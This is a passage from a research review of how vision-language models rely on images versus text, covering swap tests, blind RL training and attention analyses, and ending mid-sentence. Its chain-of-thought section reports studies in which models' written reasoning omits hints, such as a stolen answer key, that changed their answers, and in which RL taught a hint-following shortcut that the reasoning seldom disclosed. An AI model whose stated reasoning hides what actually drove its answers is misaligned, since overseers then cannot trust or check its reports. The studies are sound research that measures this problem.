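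Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) swapped the contents of two input channels in *The Illusion of Grounding*. Suppose an image shows a cat, but a document says it shows a dog. In the matching item, the image shows a dog and the document says it shows a cat. A model that answers "dog" and then "cat" followed the document both times, while one that answers "cat" and then "dog" followed the image. A model that answers "dog" both times may favor that answer regardless of the input.

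Across 816 such pairs, LLaVA-1.6 followed the document in 41% and the image in 19%, and gave the same answer twice in 41%. InternVL3 followed the document in 15% and the image in 52%, and gave the same answer twice in 33%. If the test had used only the first item of each pair, many of these fixed preferences for one answer would have looked like reliance on the document or the image.

### Training without a channel

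*Blind training* removes or blanks the images during training, and the tester compares the resulting model with one trained normally. If both improve equally, the improvement didn't require the images. This doesn't show whether the trained model uses images now, because a model that could already read them may keep doing so after training on text alone.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) swapped the images in 400 test questions to see how often two versions of a vision-language model changed their answers. One version was trained by reinforcement learning on medical text, and the other on medical images with questions. The text-trained version changed 50% of its answers and the image-trained version changed 40%. This shows that a model can train without images and still depend on them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on images, because the two versions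 also trained on different questions.

Training a model without the images can also show how well it can score from the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The wording and structure of the questions were therefore enough for a high score, though this doesn't establish that the multimodal models got their scores the same way.

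Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this kind of inference on data generated by a known process. A simulated player repeatedly chose among four options. In one condition, its choices depended on rewards and not on any habit of repeating or avoiding the last choice. A language model trained to predict those choices had a loss of 0.39 when it saw the rewards and 0.48 when it didn't, compared with 1.39 for random guessing. Past choices contained most of the information the predictor needed.

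Xie also gave the first predictor another player's rewards without retraining it. This raised its loss by 0.19, while the same change raised the true choice rule's loss by 2.07. The predictor was accurate but relied much less on rewards than the player did. A model trained to imitate chart readers could likewise predict their answers well without relying on the charts as they do.

### Four measures on the same 100 questions

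Four measures recur in this research. Let $y$ be the original correct answer and $y'$ the correct answer after a counterfactual edit. Let $a$ be the model's original answer, and let $a_{\text{swap}}$ and $a_{\text{edit}}$ be its answers after a swap and an edit.

- **Accuracy drop:** accuracy with the channel minus accuracy without it.
- **Answer-change rate:** $P(a_{\text{swap}}\neq a)$, the share of answers that change under a swap.
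- **Counterfactual accuracy:** $P(a_{\text{edit}}=y')$, the share of edited items that the model answers correctly.
- **Retention rate:** $P(a_{\text{edit}}=y\mid a=y)$, the share of originally correct answers that the model keeps after the evidence changes.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about charts and behaves as follows.

| Items | How the model answers | Original chart | No chart | Swapped chart | Edited chart |
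|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | From the wording | Right | Right | Same answer | Keeps old answer |
| 20 | Reads the chart; wording doesn't help | Right | Wrong | Changes | Right |
| 10 | Reads the chart; wording would be enough | Right | Right | Changes | Right |
| 10 | Misreads the chart; wording would be enough | Wrong | Right | Changes | Wrong |
| 20 | Misreads the chart; wording doesn't help | Wrong | Wrong | Changes | Wrong |

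Removing the charts lowers accuracy by only 10 points, from 70% to 60%. The answer-change rate is 60%, counterfactual accuracy is 30%, and the retention rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%.

The model relies on the chart for 60 questions. The accuracy drop doesn't reflect most of this reliance because removing the charts makes 20 right answers wrong but 10 wrong answers right, and doesn't affect accuracy on the 10 questions where the wording is a good substitute. Counterfactual accuracy is low partly because the model ignores some charts and partly because it misreads others. The answer-change rate counts all 60 questions, but it would be the same if the model misread all 60 charts.

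Zafar and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind on 100 radiology questions. Swapping the images lowered accuracy by 9 points for the original model and 17 points for the version trained on images, which suggests that training increased reliance on images. But the answer-change rate fell from 43% in the original model to 29% in the trained version, which they interpret as a loss of dependence on images.

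A more favorable interpretation is possible. If every question had two options, every changed answer would go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Swapping the images would then have made 26 of the original model's right answers wrong and 17 of its wrong answers right, compared with 23 and 6 after training. Most of the fall in changed answers would come from cases where the correct image had been leading the model to a wrong answer. The sample is also small. On 100 pathology questions, the text-trained version scored 9 points higher with the wrong images, but the 95% interval ran from 21 points higher to 5 points lower.

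### Guessing and unequal comparisons

Two independent random guesses among four options agree 25% of the time, so even a model whose answers before and after an input swap were unrelated would change only about 75% of them, or 50% on yes-or-no questions. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reduces these chance matches by degrading the image in steps and counting an answer as unaffected only if it stays the same at every step.

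Guessing also inflates the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them. Asadi and colleagues report that this ratio averages 70% to 80%. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. The questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still substantial.

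Retention rates are also hard to compare between models, because each model's rate covers only the questions it first got right. Suppose model A gets 90 questions right and keeps 45 of those answers after an edit, while model B gets 50 right and keeps 10. Their retention rates are 50% and 20%. But if B's 50 questions are among A's 90, and A also kept 10 answers on those 50, the two models did equally well on the questions both got right. The same caution applies to drops in accuracy. Among the leading models in *CDH-Bench* (2026), the one whose accuracy fell least on unusual images also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones.

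Basavaraj and Chandel report a similar conditional rate, the share of correct answers that a model abandons when a document contradicts the image. This rate ranged from 35% for InternVL3 to 71% for a small LLaVA model. The choice of questions matters less here because all four models initially answered between 92% and 95% of them correctly.

Asadi and colleagues propose comparing models on a common set of questions, after removing every question that any of the models answered correctly without its image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to 15.4%. This is below chance, which is possible because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly. A model that gave the same answer with and without the image would score zero on the remaining questions. Asadi and colleagues warn that these scores are useful for comparing the models that went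 through the filter, but not as absolute measures of vision.

### When keeping the answer is correct

If a model's answer stays the same after its input is changed, that is a fault only if the correct answer changed. Lan and colleagues found that two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on questions about whether an object was present when 75% of the units a model divides an image into were deleted. A rough view may be enough for such questions. When they blacked out the object, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered yes 94% of the time, but the black shape preserved the object's outline.

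Another channel may also settle the question legitimately. If an image is too blurred to read and a document is clear, a model should follow the document. Basavaraj and Chandel account for this by measuring how persuasive each channel is to the model on its own. Let $x_I$ be the change in the log-odds of an answer when the model sees only the image, $x_T$ the change when it sees only the document, and $y$ the change when it sees both. They fit

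$$y=w_I x_I+w_T x_T$$

An ideal observer with two independent sources would add their evidence, giving each a weight of 1. LLaVA-1.6 had weights of 0.63 for the image and 0.78 for the document. Suppose the image alone favors "cat" by 3 and the document alone favors "dog" by 2.5. An ideal observer would choose "cat" by 0.5, but LLaVA-1.6's weights reduce the evidence to 1.89 for "cat" and 1.95 for "dog", so it would narrowly choose "dog". InternVL3 had the opposite bias, with weights of 0.90 for the image and 0.61 for the document. The method measures the document's effect alone by using a blank gray image, so the problems with blank inputs apply here too.

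### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight a model's attention layers give to each part of the input, but a high weight on the image doesn't establish that the answer depends on it. Basavaraj and Chandel found that a low share of attention on the image predicted, though far from perfectly, that a model would follow the document. This correlation doesn't establish that attention determined the answer, and InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL on average gave the image slightly more attention when the document was misleading than when it was correct.

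*From Vision to Language* (2026) likewise argues that attention patterns can't support causal explanations without an intervention. One intervention, attention knockout, blocks the connections from the image to later parts of the input and output. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a knockout shows how much worse the model gets when a path is cut, but not whether the model normally uses that path. It instead runs the model on two versions of an input and copies the model's internal state for the image from one run into the other, which amounts to a swap test inside the model.

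### Models' own explanations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can add a hint to a question and, if it affects the answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The largest hint study covered here, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint, for example, attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key.

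A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases across five of the hints. Young excluded the sixth hint, which only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method, which combined keywords with a panel of three other models, gave a rate of 82.6%.

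| Source of the hinted answer | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint shows how much the result depends on the judge. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. *CRoS* (2026) limits this by using only questions the model first answered correctly and making them open-ended, so the model is unlikely to land on the hinted answer by luck.

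A model's final answer reveals less about which input it relied on than its reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a follow-up on almost the same cases, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", so some matches probably had nothing to do with the hint.

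Balasubramanian and colleagues found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned hints in the image even less often than hints in the text. They almost never mentioned subtle visual cues that changed their answers, such as a thicker box around one object. The written reasoning can also contradict the answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) started some models' reasoning with a misleading statement and found many cases where the final answer was correct but the reasoning supported a different one.

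*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tracked how often a model's reasoning mentioned a shortcut as the model learned it. It used reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time, so the model could get about 75% of the problems right just by following the hints. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often, but its reasoning still seldom mentioned them. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the shortcut, which was visible in the model's answers when the hints were wrong.

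## Does reinforcement learning on image questions need the images?

Reinforcement learning can improve a vision-language model's answers to questions about images even if the model sees no real images during training. Several research groups reported this in 2026. The two main explanations are that the training teaches the model to ignore images and answer from the question's wording, or that it improves general skills, such as algebra and careful calculation, which help whether or not the model can see the image.

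A tester can remove the images after training to check whether a model has learned to ignore them or has only become better at reasoning. Accuracy should fall less than it would have before training if the model has learned to ignore images, but by roughly as much if it has only become better at reasoning, because it still needs facts from the image.

### Training on damaged problems

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter (3B) and 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight vision-language model. They used the roughly 2,100 training problems with diagrams in Geometry3K. They trained with GRPO, using groups of five answers, and rewarded both correct answers and correct formatting.

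Besides a normal run, the experiment included three runs with damaged problems. In the first, a blank image replaced every diagram. In the second, each problem had a random diagram from another problem. In the third, a program deleted the conditions and the question from the text but kept the diagram. Some diagrams still showed the given lengths and angles, or marked the quantity to find.

They then tested every model on four benchmarks of visual mathematics, with the text and images intact. The scores are percentages.

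| Model and training | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before RL | 18.19 | 34.82 | 51.40 | 54.48 | 39.72 |
| 3B, normal | 22.73 | 37.72 | 58.40 | 60.11 | 44.74 |
| 3B, blank images | 20.95 | 35.10 | 56.40 | 56.55 | 42.25 |
| 3B, random images | 20.86 | 35.76 | 58.00 | 55.17 | 42.45 |
| 3B, text removed | 19.97 | 35.53 | 58.50 | 55.34 | 42.34 |
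| 7B, before RL | 27.70 | 45.20 | 67.00 | 63.68 | 50.89 |
| 7B, normal | 28.13 | 47.56 | 70.00 | 68.39 | 53.52 |
| 7B, blank images | 28.39 | 48.86 | 68.50 | 66.84 | 53.15 |
| 7B, random images | 27.27 | 49.90 | 71.40 | 68.33 | 54.23 |
| 7B, text removed | 26.81 | 49.39 | 70.10 | 67.76 | 53.51 |

The 3B model gained 5.0 points on average from normal training and 2.5 to 2.7 points from the damaged versions. The 7B model gained 2.6 points from normal training and 2.3 to 3.3 from the damaged versions.

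On the 7B model, training with random images scored 0.7 points higher than training with the correct ones, but a lead of that size can depend on the training settings. When Zhang and colleagues increased the group size from five answers to 15, the gap between normal and blank-image training grew from 0.4 points to 1.2. Normal training averaged 55.00 with the larger groups, and blank-image training averaged 53.85.

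Ye and colleagues found similar proportions on Geometry3K's own test problems. Over three runs with different random seeds, normal training raised the 3B model's accuracy by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. Training raised it by 12.5 points with gray images and by 13.7 points with no image. On the 7B model, gray images gave 78% of the normal gain, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%.

### Moving a physics problem from text to image

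Many geometry problems state most of what matters in words, so it may not be surprising that a model can learn from them without diagrams. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, tried blind training on physics problems chosen because they seemed to need their images. They also built a benchmark that presents each of 1,000 physics problems in four ways, always with the same answer:

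- **Level 1:** the text contains everything.
- **Level 2:** a diagram shows the structure, such as how the parts of a circuit connect, and the text gives the quantities.
- **Level 3:** the diagram also contains the labels and numbers.
- **Level 4:** a single image contains the whole problem, including a handwritten statement of it.

Across 15 existing models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% at Level 1 to 35.8% at Level 4. More than half of the drop came between Levels 2 and 3, when the models had to read quantities from the diagram and match them to the right objects. A group of 100 high-school students scored about the same at Level 1 (54.0%) as at Level 4 (56.0%).

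The researchers trained on about 8,000 other problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images. They ran the same reinforcement learning twice, once with the real images and once with black ones, and tested both models with real images. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| | Before RL | Normal RL | Blind RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 accuracy | 9.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Level 4 accuracy | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
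| Gap between the levels | 3.5 points | 7.5 points | 7.9 points |

The blind run, trained with only black images, finished two to three points ahead at each level. That gap could easily be chance, with at most 1,000 problems per level. The more notable result is that the blind run's accuracy about doubled at Level 4, where the test problems were entirely visual.

Xiang and colleagues argue that better use of images would have narrowed the gap between text and image, but both kinds of training widened it. They attribute most of the improvement to general physics skills, such as choosing the right law and rearranging equations.

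Most of the widening in the gap is what one would expect from a model that got better at physics and reads diagrams about as well as it used to. Before training, its Level 4 accuracy was 65% of its Level 1 accuracy. If that ratio had stayed the same, the improvement at Level 1 alone would have widened the gap to 6.5 points in the normal run and 7.4 in the blind one. The actual gaps were only slightly larger, so they don't show that the model got worse at using images.

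Training with real images was clearly better than blind training for Qwen3-VL-4B on two other benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, which include physics problems with diagrams. On the mathematics benchmarks MathVerse and MMK12, blind training often produced much of the gain that training with real images did, and sometimes matched or slightly exceeded it.

### Learning from problems that lack their images

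A model can learn from a problem it can't solve if it sometimes guesses the right answer. Before RL, Zhang and colleagues' 7B model answered 9.7% of Geometry3K questions correctly with blank images. If every question had that chance of success, about 40% of groups of five answers would contain both right and wrong ones and so provide a training signal. The true share would be lower because some questions are easier to guess than others, but many groups would still provide a signal.

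Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these lucky answers contain sound reasoning, which the reward then reinforces. Blind training could also reward reliance on clues that are useless outside the data set, such as a tendency for the correct option to be the roundest number.

To find the source of the gains, Xiang and colleagues deleted parts of the text during blind training. When they deleted a quarter of the text, Qwen3-VL-4B's best gain was about 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12. When they deleted all of it, the gain was nearly zero on MathVerse and less than one point on MMK12. The physics results were noisier, but those gains also almost disappeared without any text.

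They also deleted one kind of text at a time, such as formulas, numbers or answer options. In mathematics, the answer options were a visible source of shortcuts. In physics, no single kind of text explained the gains, which remained after most of the deletions.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that blind training exploits leftover wording and regularities in the data. Deleting the text shows that the gains depend on it, but this can't fully separate shortcuts from better reasoning, because the text contains both clues to the answer and the problem the model practices on. With a black image and no text, the model has nothing to reason about. Zhang and colleagues' model improved when the text was missing but the diagram remained, so wording isn't the only possible source of such gains.

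Xiang and colleagues varied the share of black images in training from 10% to 90% and found gains throughout, with no steady rise or fall. This doesn't fit well with the simpler explanation that training on nothing but black images has some peculiar effect, since the gains should then change steadily as the share rises.

Learning to write answers in the format the grader requires accounts for some of the gain but not most of it. After the format reward had passed 90%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gained 21.2 points on MMK12 in normal training and 19.1 in blind training. On MathVerse it gained 9.6 and 3.9. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 3B model on blank images, rewarding only the format raised the average by 1.3 points, while rewarding only correctness raised it by 3.3.

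### Testing without images

Zhang and colleagues gave their trained models the four mathematics benchmarks with blank images and found only small improvements. If reinforcement learning had mainly taught the models to answer from the wording, their scores without images should have improved much more.

| Model and training | With images | With blank images | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
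| 3B, before RL | 39.72 | 23.82 | 60% |
| 3B, normal | 44.74 | 26.12 | 58% |
| 3B, blank images | 42.25 | 25.45 | 60% |
| 7B, before RL | 50.89 | 29.20 | 57% |
| 7B, normal | 53.52 | 30.68 | 57% |
| 7B, blank images | 53.15 | 31.54 | 59% |

The share of accuracy that models kept without images barely changed, even for models that saw only blank images during RL. When tested on blank images, these models did not clearly outperform the normally trained ones, so they hadn't specialized in guessing.

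Ye and colleagues found a larger contrast on Geometry3K. Normal training improved the 3B model by 23.8 points with the test images and 3.6 points without them. Training on gray images improved it by 12.5 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore depended on seeing an image during the test, although the model could learn about half of it without seeing the images in training. These results are hard to explain if the models learned to ignore images, and they fit the view that RL improved how the models use the facts an image provides.

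In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion and propose a training method to make models more sensitive to images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 visual reasoning questions, once with GRPO and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then removed the test images or replaced them with plain black or white ones. According to the abstract, the trained models "maintain or surprisingly improve performance" without images.

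| Training | Original images | Black or white images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, average of six benchmarks | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO, average of six benchmarks | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

The claim of improvement holds for only part of this table. The GRPO model got worse on all six benchmarks, both with black or white images and with no images. With black or white images, the DAPO model improved on two benchmarks, including a 3.5-point rise on MathVista, but got worse on the other four and slightly worse on average. With no images, it improved on three benchmarks and got worse on three, and its average rose by half a point, the only increase among the four averages.

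The detailed results also contain an error. They list the GRPO model's MathVista score without images as 34.1%, alongside a drop of 3.5 points from 65.5%, which would make the score 62.0%. The reported average is consistent only with 62.0%.

The claim that accuracy barely changes matters more, and it conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' results. Both groups trained the same base model with GRPO. With blank images, Zhang and colleagues' model fell from 70.0% to 33.4% on MathVista and from 68.4% to 40.9% on We-Math. Gao and colleagues' model fell only from 65.5% to 64.8% on MathVista and from 66.1% to 65.2% on We-Math.

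The two groups used different training data and graders, which could explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues also don't report the untrained model's score with blank images. The nearest comparison is their test with partly masked images, which lowered the untrained 7B model's average by 15.4 points. If the two tests are comparable, training greatly reduced the model's reliance on images, but partly masked and blank images can affect a model differently.

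One of the paper's examples raises a further doubt. The question asks how many items in a chart sold fewer than five units in at least one store. The DAPO model's response without the image names the items and gives sales of 6 and 3 for one, 9 and 5 for another, and 5 and 7 for a third. Its response with the image gives the same numbers. The paper calls the numbers in the response without the image hallucinated, but they aren't in the question, and a guess would be very unlikely to match them all.

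The model may have memorized the question, or the test may not have fully removed the image. The match could also come from Gemini-3-Pro, which the researchers used to shorten the responses for publication. Either of the first two possibilities would undermine the blind scores as a measure of reasoning from the wording, and the paper doesn't rule out either one. Gao and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence than the results of the two studies that found large losses.

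### Accuracy and image sensitivity in medicine

The best evidence that RL can reduce reliance on images comes from medical questions. Zafar and colleagues compared the text-trained and image-trained medical models described earlier with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model both started from. Besides swapping the images, they tested each question with a gray image, using 400 questions from four benchmarks. Their main scores measure different kinds of dependence on the image.

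| Score | What it measures | Before RL | RL on text | RL on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers with the correct image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score | Accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with a swapped one | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Blank drop | Accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with a gray one | 13.0 points | 11.5 points | 12.5 points |
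| Image sensitivity | Answers that change when the image is swapped | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Visual benefit rate | Right with the correct image, wrong with a swapped one | 26.8% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Visual harm rate | Wrong with the correct image, right with a swapped one | 14.0% | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | The response describes the image, but a swap doesn't change the answer | 38% | 40% | 43% |

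After training on images, the model was slightly more accurate and changed its answer less often when the image changed. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary by the same researchers, calls this a trade-off in which rewarding correct answers can weaken visual analysis.

Image sensitivity fell by 8.4 points, but not all of that fall concerns useful information from the image. The visual benefit rate fell by 3.6 points and the visual harm rate by 0.7. The other 4.1 points, about half of the fall, come from questions that the model got wrong with either image, where it now switches less often from one wrong answer to another.

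The sample also limits how precise these averages are. Treating the two models' answers as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 2 to 15 points for the fall in image sensitivity. The visual reliance score fell by 2.7 points, and the same method gives an interval from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 6.

On PMC-VQA, a benchmark whose training questions the image-trained model had practiced on, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the correct images, from 29% to 48% with gray ones, and from 25% to 44% with swapped ones. It improved most when the image was missing or wrong, as one would expect if it had learned clues in that data set's wording. But on the radiology questions discussed earlier, accuracy rose with the correct images and barely changed with swapped ones. The same training may therefore have taught the model shortcuts for PMC-VQA and better use of images for the radiology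 questions.

The study also shows that a model's descriptions of an image don't reliably indicate whether it relied on that image. Swapping the image left 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers unchanged, compared with 60.9% among responses that made specific visual claims.

### Better reasoning or better vision

For mathematics and physics, most of the evidence suggests that RL improved general reasoning, and there is much less evidence that it improved vision. MathVerse presents the same problems with different amounts of text. Zhang and colleagues' normally trained 7B model gained 5.0 points on the versions with the most text, but only 0.8 to 1.9 points on the versions that left more of the information in the diagram. On the versions with the most text, the gain was 1.8 points when the test images were blank, so the model still needed the diagram for much of its improvement.

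A possible reason is that a reasoning error affects the reward more directly than a small misreading of the image. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) finds that rewards for final answers are more closely tied to the quality of a model's reasoning than to the accuracy of its perception, and so provide a weak signal for improving perception.

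Studies of the models' internals support the same conclusion. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared models from three published training recipes before and after reinforcement learning. After RL, the parts of the model that write the reasoning attended more to the image, mostly in the middle and later layers. Freezing those layers during RL removed most of the gains, while freezing the early layers, which handle simple recognition, had much less effect. Copying the changed layers into the pre-RL models mainly improved their reasoning and their ability to connect it with what the image showed.

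Li and colleagues also counted the questions each model got right with the image but wrong with a black image in its place. This count didn't rise consistently with training, although the benchmark scores did. The count is an imperfect measure of how well a model reads images, because it falls when the model learns to answer more of the questions without the image, even if its ability to read images hasn't changed.

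Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their trained model still attended to the image, but they examined only one problem. These findings count against the idea that RL makes models ignore images, but they don't rule it out, because attention is only weak evidence of reliance.

RL can also make a model better at using images when the task is hard to do without them. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four visual environments, including a sliding-box puzzle and a grid with holes to avoid. Success in the puzzle rose from 13% to 80%. The model also improved by up to about 11 points on separate questions about still images from these environments, such as how many holes a picture showed. Training it to imitate expert players produced no such gain.

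The researchers then trained small classifiers to read the same facts from the model's internal states. After RL, the classifiers did no better than before on the output of the image encoder, which first processes the picture, but they did better on later layers. This suggests that the model learned to make more use of information it already had. Attention to the image rose only slightly, but increasing it by a fixed amount in the model before RL reproduced part of the gain. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the researchers had to search for an amount that worked.

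These environments show that RL can strengthen a model's use of images, but they don't show that the training images caused the improvement, because no model was trained blind (without the images) for comparison. Ye and colleagues made that comparison on a task whose wording reveals almost nothing about the answer, and blind training produced essentially none of the normal gain.

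## How does the choice form during training, and can it be undone?

Ye and colleagues' task shows labeled points on a coordinate grid. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming it, so the model has to find the point before reading its position. Each scene has a twin that differs in one fact. In one pair, the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6. Some twins change the picture but not the answer, so a model can't succeed by changing its answer whenever the picture changes.

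The 2,880 training prompts used scenes with 8 or 12 points, and half of the prompts asked only which point fit a description. The main test used scenes with 20 points. Before training, only 133 of 46,080 answers sampled from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the images were right. With the images, the model was right often enough for many GRPO groups to contain both right and wrong answers. Ye and colleagues call a task "visually resolvable" if it requires the image and the model can learn it.

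### Adding a caption

Three versions of the model trained with the same prompts, reward and number of steps. One used the real images, another used gray images, and the third used the real images, each with a caption written by a larger model that hadn't seen the question. From such captions alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of the coordinate questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% of those about 12-point scenes.

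The results below are averages over three random seeds after 30 steps. None of these tests included captions. In the last column, the question names the point, and the model must answer correctly for both scenes in a pair.

| Training | Right answers in training, step 30 | Unnamed point, 20-point scenes | Change | Named point, both scenes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 42.5% | – | 76.8% |
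| Real images | 97–99% | 74.8% | +32.3 points | 90.7% |
| Real images and captions | 97–99% | 54.5% | +12.0 points | 81.1% |
| Gray images | 2–5% | 39.5% | −3.0 points | 77.2% |

The gray run shows that the improvement came from the training images. It is weaker evidence about how a model chooses between inputs, because the model in that run received almost no reward for correctness. At the first step, at least 95% of its groups on coordinate questions contained no correct answer.

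The caption run is a better test of that choice. It used the same images as the normal run and ended with almost the same reward, but the model learned little more than a third as much about finding points. This resembles blocking, because the model started training with 52% to 57% of its answers right with captions, compared with 29% to 34% without them, so it had fewer mistakes to correct by using the image.

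Part of the gap could come from testing the model without the captions it had during training. But when the researchers included captions in the test, it still scored 61% to 65.5%, below every run trained on images alone. They conclude that it had learned to read the captions. It must also have learned something about the images, since it gained 12 points on the test without captions. Neither test supplied the caption without the image, so the results don't show how much the model relied on each.

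### When training improves the use of images

The normal run's reward had nearly reached its maximum by step 13, but the model kept improving at finding points in the harder scenes until about step 75. On the main test, one run rose from 74% at step 30 to 87.5% at step 100. The training reward would therefore have been a poor guide to when the model had finished learning to use the images.

The improvement carried over to a related kind of question that the model had never trained on. When the question named the point, accuracy on 20-point scenes rose from 62% to 95%. The improvement carried over less to other kinds of pictures, and two runs gained only 3 and 5 percentage points on a separate set of marked plots.

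Ordinary training data did much less. Training the 7B model on Geometry3K raised its geometry score by about 25 points but barely changed its accuracy at finding points in 20-point scenes, which went from 47% to 46%. Ye and colleagues then mixed the coordinate task with ViRL39K, the collection of visual reasoning questions that Gao and colleagues used. The results come from one run per mixture.

| Share of coordinate questions in training | Change in finding points, 20-point scenes | Accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions |
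|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | +27.0 points | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

The untrained model scored 50.9% on the ViRL39K questions, so making a third of the data depend on the image was enough to produce most of the improvement, though it reduced progress on ordinary questions.

A model can also lose visual skill late in training. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on Geometry3K in two 400-step runs, and this time they also updated the part of the model that processes images. Its geometry score rose from 17.5% to about 44% in one run and 45% in the other. The share of named-point pairs it got right started at 45.5%, rose slightly by step 100, then fell to about 41% in both runs. These runs differed from the shorter ones in several ways, so the cause of the decline is unclear.

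In the four visual environments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues compared 10 checkpoints over 150 training steps. Most of the improvement in how well they could read visual facts from the language model's internal states came within the first three checkpoints.

### Shuffled frames and a penalty

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) followed one form of reliance through training in more detail. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning on questions about videos, then tested saved checkpoints on 640 other questions about the order or progress of events. The model answered each five-option question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. The frame-shuffling score, which Xu calls a "visual-hacking score", is the share of answers that stay the same.

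When the reward covered only correctness and format, the score stayed between about 0.75 and 0.78 until around step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve, though it lasted 80 steps instead of 500. Xu interprets the rise as the model suddenly learning a shortcut, in which it stops using the video and answers from language patterns.

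Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that survive shuffling. The reward was

$$r=0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda h$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for correct formatting, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and the model gives the same answer to the shuffled video. Each of these is otherwise 0. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$.

The score settled at 0.91 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of strength 1, and 0.48 with a penalty of strength 2. At strength 1, it rose to about 0.89 before falling within the run's 150 steps, so the behavior was at least partly reversible.

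The timing of the penalty also seemed to matter. Xu took checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with the penalty at strength 1. The score fell to 0.60 when the penalty started before the rise, and ended between 0.74 and 0.78 when it started during the rise and between 0.78 and 0.88 when it started afterwards. Xu concludes that a penalty works best before the shortcut has formed.

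### What the penalty rewards

The reward equation suggests another explanation for the falling scores. These are the rewards for a well-formatted answer.

| Answer to the ordered video | Answer to the shuffled video | No penalty | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Different | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | Same | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Same or different | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

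At strength 1, a wrong answer earns more than a right answer that survives shuffling. The difference is only 0.1, but standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two right answers that survive shuffling and two wrong answers, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update therefore discourages the right answers as strongly as it would normally encourage them.

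More generally, let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the same right answer to the shuffled video. A right answer to the ordered video then earns $1-\lambda q$ on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1. Being right pays better only if

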